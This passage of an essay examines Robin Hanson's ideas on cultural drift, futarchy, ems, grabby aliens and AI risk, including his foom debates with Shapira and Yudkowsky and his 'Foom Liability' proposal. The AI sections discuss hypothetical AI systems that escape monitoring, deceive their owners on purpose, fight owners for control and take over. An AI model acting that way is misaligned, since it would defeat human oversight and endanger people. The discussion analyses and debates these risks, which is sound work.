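The viewer who wrote about the recording made a related complaint, arguing that if the Amish replace a culture that fails to reproduce, selection is working as it should. Hanson asked the audience to look at culture from the outside, yet everything he feared losing, such as liberal values and innovation, matters to people inside modern culture. The viewer asked why he didn't simply say that a culture these people love is shrinking.

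A comment under *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, evidently by Hanson, largely accepts this. He wrote that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop the Christians from replacing it, and that the outside view is meant to make people notice the threat. *Our Big Oops* gives the more general reply that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something needs to have descendants.

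This is a good reason to care about adaptation, but only as a means. It can't settle how much freedom or equality a society should give up to last longer. Ideas can also outlive the people who held them, as Roman law did. When the interviewer brought up monasteries, Hanson replied that Rome's successors lost any knowledge that needed a large economy and destroyed much of what offended them.

Many of the changes that Hanson calls drift also look like progress, and he lists democracy and gender equality among the things a decline would endanger. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, pressed him on this in 2024 or later, in a 25-minute conversation posted as *Hanson-Caplan Dialogue on Cultural Drift*. One listener, paraphrasing from memory, said Caplan argued that Hanson's writing suggests that doom is certain and that premodern cultures were better. In conversation, Hanson's claim sounded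 more modest, that doom is possible and, like an asteroid strike, worth some effort to prevent.

Hanson replies that the winners of every cultural fight have a story about why their victory was good, so the stories prove little. He told Rutt that he had no firm view about any one change but guessed that a thousand of them together had done harm. The guess makes sense if most unchecked changes are like mutations, which usually harm an organism already suited to its surroundings. But Hanson also says that the surroundings have changed enormously since 1700. Old norms may now fit badly, which would give new ones a better chance of being improvements.

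People also argue about norms before they change them, a practice Agnes Callard defends. Hanson doubts that this helps much, because he thinks reason developed after cultural copying and mostly justifies choices people have already made.

### The Two Cultures

Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, had debated Hanson on the same stage that Saturday morning. According to the programme, "Agnes is a humanist", Hanson belonged to "science/tech culture", and the two would battle it out. The debate's title comes from C. P. Snow, the scientist and novelist who complained in 1959 that scientists and literary intellectuals no longer understood each other.

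The best guide to Hanson and Callard's positions is *Two Cultures again. with Alok Singh*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting from around New Year 2025. Callard says in it that they had already discussed the subject on the podcast and then at Manifest, where Singh was in the audience. Singh had apparently told her that science deserved a better defence than it had received. The account below is based on this episode, and they may have put things differently on stage.

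Hanson's theory is that scientists and engineers reason with elaborate systems, such as thermodynamics or decision theory, while people in the humanities rely on ordinary logic. Systems let researchers specialise, build on earlier results and agree on who is good. They also encourage researchers to set aside controversial questions by making assumptions about them. But he conceded that scientists often drop their usual standards when they approach subjects people care about deeply. He said economists try to keep a neutral method even there.

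In Callard's view, the humanities begin with caring. Nobody can choose a society's values without already having some, so she thinks the task is to reason respectably despite bias. She believes questions of value have right answers, though people may need more than a few thousand years to find them. Her main example was cultural drift, which she called arguably the biggest problem humanity faces. She said people in the humanities were the only ones who might help, because scientists wait for someone else to tell them what is valuable. Whether they would succeed was "a separate question", but she thought they would deserve blame for not trying.

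She also complained that Hanson never explains why it is better for values to be adaptive. He did not address this in the conversation, but said that people seem to turn to the humanities for some needs and to science for others, and that they are probably roughly right. Singh objected that scientists can also ask what is worth wanting. Hanson thought it mattered more who was actually asking, and credited the humanities with doing so.

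Callard has found a real gap in Hanson's argument. He advises people to choose the few things they most value and package them with something adaptive, but they can't make that choice by measuring what survives. Better answers about value would not stop the process he describes, though, because a society could learn exactly which values are right and still be displaced by a society with other values and more children. Hanson could also have replied that the humanities may have helped to cause the problem, since by his own account modernists in art and literature were among the first to seek cultural change for its own sake.

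Callard and Hanson agreed more on why the two sides dislike each other. Callard suspected that educated people know they have only half of the knowledge they should have, and disparage the other half to feel better. Hanson suggested that the dislike comes from grades, with science students resenting low essay marks that nobody fully explained and humanities students resenting science for showing them so clearly that they were bad at it.

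### Can futarchy fix culture?

Hanson combined his two subjects at the third festival. Manifest's *Schedule*, a preview of the 2025 programme, lists him on a Sunday panel about the past and future of advanced prediction markets. It also lists a talk on Friday 6 June, "Robin Hanson: Can Futarchy fix culture?", without an abstract. The summary of a post on Overcoming Bias that spring suggests that his answer was a cautious yes. He saw an "off chance" if someone showed that futarchy worked, a large place adopted it, and voters there chose a goal that a collapsing civilization could not meet.

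In the *Nothing Human* interview, Hanson explained the choice of goal by saying that people won't make big sacrifices to prevent something as abstract as cultural drift, but they might for a goal they hold sacred, such as getting a million people to live in space or ending death from old age. Both goals would be very hard to reach in a declining civilization, so markets that picked policies to advance them would also tend to pick ones that counter decline. Preserving nature would not work as a goal, he argued, because a shrinking society can still do that.

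In *The End Of Culture*, published on Overcoming Bias in July 2026, Hanson set aside both a return to the harsh conditions of 1700 and the division of the world into insular units. He now prefers deliberate steering, in which markets might estimate how well small groups will do in the long run, and the groups' leaders would be rewarded when the estimates rose and fired when they fell.

Such markets would have to price outcomes a century or more away, with all the difficulties of conditional prices and very little past experience to learn from. People would also have to let a futarchy act on those prices. Hanson expects it to change culture through taxes or films, for example, but people in the West think they should choose their own values. If they rejected every way of influencing them, he said, the futarchy would have to give up and leave the goal to the next civilization.

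## AI futures: the live interview and the work behind it

Hanson thinks that cheap human-level AI could keep the world economy growing even as population shrinks. He discussed AI briefly at Manifest in his interview with Steve Hsu. The episode page for Hsu's podcast, Manifold, lists the chapter as "Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation Question" but has no transcript. Hanson's views are easier to follow in his writing and in his other interviews, from 2019 to 2026. These show what he thought around the time of the festival, though not what he told Hsu.

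### One system against the world

Hanson argues against the fear of foom, the sudden rise of one self-improving AI to overwhelming power. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 interview with the writer Richard Hanania, he says his main reason is that the world has grown steadily through many innovations, most of which made a modest difference to one region or industry. Foom would require a single venture, too small for the rest of the world to notice, to outgrow everything else in a short time, and its goals would have to change radically along the way.

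Hanson doubts that intelligence would let a machine do what ordinary ventures can't. He says people already invest wherever improvement is cheapest, until an extra dollar earns about the same everywhere after allowing for risk. If intelligence were an unusually good investment, a fund that bought shares in the smartest companies would beat the market, and he says it wouldn't. He adds that any large corporation is already a kind of superintelligence. Walmart, Hanania's example, can do far more than any one person and can improve itself, but it hasn't taken over the world.

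The point about investment describes the present well but is of little use in predicting a new kind of machine. An investor in 1700 could have found similar returns in every trade and learned nothing about the coming of steam power.

Hanson quantified his case in July 2024, a month after the festival, in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), he broke foom into seven assumptions: a weak system improves itself by many orders of magnitude; nobody monitors and stops it; its abilities are broad; it acts on its own goals; it no longer serves its owners; its values have moved away from those of its makers; and no other AI notices and opposes it. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance of all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Hanson puts the risk below 1%.

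Shapira objected that anyone can make a view look unlikely by splitting it into enough assumptions, and that these assumptions are connected. A system that had become vastly more able and had its own goals would probably also get past its monitors. Such connections greatly affect the combined probability, which is 13% if the first assumption has a 50% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold. Hanson replied that Shapira would have to name the underlying event that makes all the assumptions come true together. Shapira's candidate is a large, rapid jump in intelligence, which Hanson had been arguing about for sixteen years.

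### Yudkowsky's case

In 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of AI catastrophe, on Overcoming Bias, where both then blogged. Yudkowsky argued that growth had been steady because people could improve their tools and institutions but not their own brains. An AI that could redesign itself would remove this limit, he said, since each improvement would help it find the next. He thought this could happen suddenly and within a single project. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to an enormous difference in power.

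Shapira defended a similar view in 2024, using a distinction from the earlier debate that has three levels. The top level contains the processes that find new designs, such as natural selection and human brains. The second contains improvements to those processes, such as writing and science, and the third contains particular inventions, such as the light bulb. Hanson would put culture at the top with natural selection, because he attributes human success to copying. He said that people have had their brains for half a million years, and that perhaps a brain a quarter of the size would have been enough. On this view, a cleverer machine adds to a stock of innovations that everyone shares.

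Shapira thought of a good reply after the debate. Hanson says the spread of innovations usually matters more for growth than their invention. Inside one giant AI, an innovation could spread in under a millisecond. So even if culture was the key to human success, a large population of AI copies might grow very fast by itself.

Hanson does expect fast growth. In his main scenario, as Shapira describes it, something makes the world economy go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling every two months. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in a year. But he expects the whole world to speed up together, because its parts trade with and learn from one another.

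The dispute therefore depends on whether intelligence is a distinct ability that people can raise quickly without improving much else, and whether the gains would stay inside one system. Yudkowsky's argument requires both to be true. Human prehistory doesn't settle the first question, because brains and culture grew together for so long. On the second, Hanson points out that places that grow faster than the rest of the world have never done so for long. Shapira replies that this is true only of people, since apes had no share in human growth and horses lost theirs once people stopped needing them for transport. The history Hanson cites is reassuring only if AIs continue to need people or care about them.

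### Rivals, laws and descendants

If many AIs have similar abilities, Hanson expects them to keep one another in check, as companies and governments do now. He also relies on law, as he did in a 2009 essay, "Prefer Law to Values". He told Shapira that travellers look at a country's crime rate before visiting, rather than polling the locals about their values. He wants people and AIs to share the same legal, financial and political systems, because AIs with separate systems would have fewer ties to people and less reason to avoid disrupting them.

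Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson accepted that laws can change suddenly and said that someone moving to a country for good would need a longer forecast than a visitor. That is a weak answer, since humanity would be living in the AIs' world permanently, with nowhere else to go. Shared institutions are a better answer, because AIs would need contracts and property to deal with each other and so might hesitate to damage a system they all used. But governments have often taken away a minority's rights while protecting everyone else's property, and the AIs might do the same.

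Hanson also thinks people worry too much about whether AIs will share their values. He told Hanania that artificial life would eventually rule the planet and would probably not be much like us. In *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* (2026), an interview with Geoff Nielsen, he compared this to farmers replacing foragers and industrialists replacing farmers. Values have changed so much over history that he doesn't expect the future to share his, or much need it to. He wants it to be full of lives about as worthwhile as human lives have been, in a civilization that keeps growing. This helps explain why he fears strange descendants less than cultural drift, which he thinks could end growth.

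The comparison with earlier generations addresses only part of the fear. Children often reject their parents' values but rarely kill their parents. Hanson's list of replacements also includes foragers taking over from other primates, which harmed those primates.

### Foom Liability

Hanson's main policy proposal on AI doesn't require anyone to accept his low estimate of the risk. In *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, he looks for a rule that would help a lot if foom is likely and do little harm if it isn't. He expects many near misses for every AI that escapes control and kills everyone, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. Making companies pay heavily for near misses would give them a reason to prevent the worst case too.

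Owners would be liable even if they had been careful, as people are now when they use dynamite or keep tigers. They would have to carry insurance so that they could pay. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
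- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people on purpose
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2 and an AI does $1 million of harm. If three conditions apply, the owner owes $11 million × 2³, or $88 million. If all eight apply, the owner owes about $2.8 billion.

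Daniel Filan, who drew on the proposal for his session at Manifest, had discussed related ideas two months earlier on his podcast AXRP, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Weil explained why ordinary damages, which only compensate victims, can't deter the largest disasters. A company whose AI killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, and no plausible insurance policy would cover the rest. He therefore proposed adding punitive damages to compensation. Hanson's formula makes punitive damages larger the closer an accident came to foom.

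Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if it applied worldwide. A LessWrong user, in a reply also called *Foom Liability*, first thought it amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but on reflection preferred it to a pause. The user suggested that the most ambitious labs insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, which would give whoever had to pay a good reason to study the risks.

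The formula would be hard to apply. Each condition in the example doubles the damages, so a company would dispute whether its AI had been "agentic" or had deceived anyone on purpose. Near misses often have no victim to bring a case, and the company may be the only one that knows about them, so heavy damages would give it a reason not to report them.

In a note dated 9 June 2024, the last day of that year's festival, Hanson added that most of the money should go to people other than the victims, because otherwise some people might gain from being harmed. (He wrote that victims should get little more than D, but D is the whole sum, so he probably meant H.) Nothing on record connects the note to Filan's session.

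### Ems

*The Age of Em* describes a different route to human-level AI. This route needs three technologies: scanners that can record a brain in fine detail, models of how each type of brain cell processes signals, and computers cheap and fast enough to run the result. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read.

Once one em exists, copies are cheap, which drives down wages. Suppose an em engineer earns $20 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware and energy. Each extra copy makes a profit of $18 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to nearly $2. Wages for human engineers don't fall like this because producing another engineer takes more than twenty years. Humans couldn't live on an em's wage, so they would have to live on what they owned. That depends on Hanson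 being right that property law would survive.

Today's leading AI models are made by training, not by scanning a brain. A developer adjusts billions of numbers until the system predicts text and performs tasks well, and often can't say in advance how it will behave. An em, or brain emulation, would start with a particular person's memories and habits. The argument about wages applies to both, since trained models are also easy to copy, but an em's behaviour is easier to predict, which Hanson told Nielsen was why he chose ems for a book. He said that if the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with a 1% chance deserves one.

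He also told Nielsen that in the last few years he has come to fear that the age of ems will arrive later than he had hoped. But he still sees a substantial chance that ems will be the first human-level AI. That estimate looks too high in 2026, when trained models do expert work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson has also tried to estimate where a civilization that keeps growing would meet others. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models how grabby aliens, which visibly change whatever they occupy, would spread through space. Hanson explained the model's three parameters on Lex Fridman's podcast in *Alien Civilizations, UFOs, and the Future of Humanity*.

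One is the number of "hard steps", such as the first cells or photosynthesis, between dead matter and advanced life. On an average planet, each step would take far longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step is roughly proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing six grows as time to the sixth power. A planet with ten times as long has a million (10⁶) times the chance.

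The estimate of six steps comes from the Earth's history. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they should be spaced about evenly, with a similar gap at each end, so n steps make n + 1 gaps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and the Earth has about 1.1 billion years left for complex life. In a window of roughly 5.4 billion years, gaps of 1.1 billion imply about four steps, and gaps of 0.4 billion imply twelve or thirteen. Six is a middle figure. The choice matters because with three steps, ten times as long would raise the chance only a thousandfold.

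The second parameter sets how often grabby civilizations appear. Hanson estimates it by assuming that humanity's date is typical of when such civilizations begin. The third is how fast they expand. If they expanded at 1% of the speed of light, our sky would contain visibly altered spheres larger than the full moon. We see none, so they must be much faster. Light from a very fast civilization would reach us only shortly before the civilization itself.

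The model could explain why humans appeared so early. Many stars will last for trillions of years, so if advanced life becomes much more likely with time, most of it should appear far in the future. But grabby aliens would have filled the universe by then, leaving no room for newcomers. The paper estimates that they already control 40–50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

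In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question whether there were any hard steps. They argue that complex life may have had to wait for changes in the environment, such as more oxygen, and then evolved without needing much luck. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out. If they are right, the sixth power has little support and humans may not be early.

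### The forecasts in late 2026

Hanson has long advised waiting to work on AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he said it was probably too soon to put effort into the problem. In 2024 he told Shapira that AI was still too far away, and that people usually fix a technology's problems once they can test real versions of it.

Shapira thinks some problems will be too hard to fix by then. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people can't rate work that is beyond them, such as a huge program written by a superhuman AI. Shapira told Hanson that OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that this kind of training would not be enough for superintelligent AI. Hanson wasn't troubled, because he thought any firm whose product some people consider risky would want to look concerned. That motive may explain why the companies admit the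 problem, but it doesn't solve the problem of training AI on work that people can't rate.

Hanson underestimated how general AI systems would become. In 2023 he told Hanania that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools, and that people who worried about AIs with goals could just use AIs without them. General-purpose agents have since become a main product of the leading labs.

His forecast of how fast AI would advance has held up no better. In July 2024 he agreed that people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, and according to Shapira he thought human-level AI could take a century. Programmers have already seen their work change. In October 2025 the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that two months later he tried some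 new agents and said he had never felt so far behind. The forecast for 2100 could still come true, because people would need to remain better than AI at only a few jobs. But a century now looks far too long for much intellectual work, starting with programming.

Hanson would rather judge AI by jobs than by such impressions. He told Shapira he would be alarmed by a marked rise in the rate at which AI takes over tasks, and in the revenue of the companies supplying it. According to the research group Sage, the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.5 billion in December 2025, up from very little three years before. Revenue alone doesn't show how many tasks AI has taken over, but by Hanson's test this growth is a reason to look more closely at where the change is speeding up.

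Hanson expects there to be time to react, because he thinks an acceleration would build up over something like five years and show in the growth figures. Shapira doubts that this is long enough. He compares people to tigers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The tigers had decades to respond to human industry but could adapt only by evolving, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson answers that other species were very poor at monitoring threats and coordinating against them, whereas people can do both. Those abilities help only if governments act on the early signs, but Hanson advises waiting until concrete problems appear.
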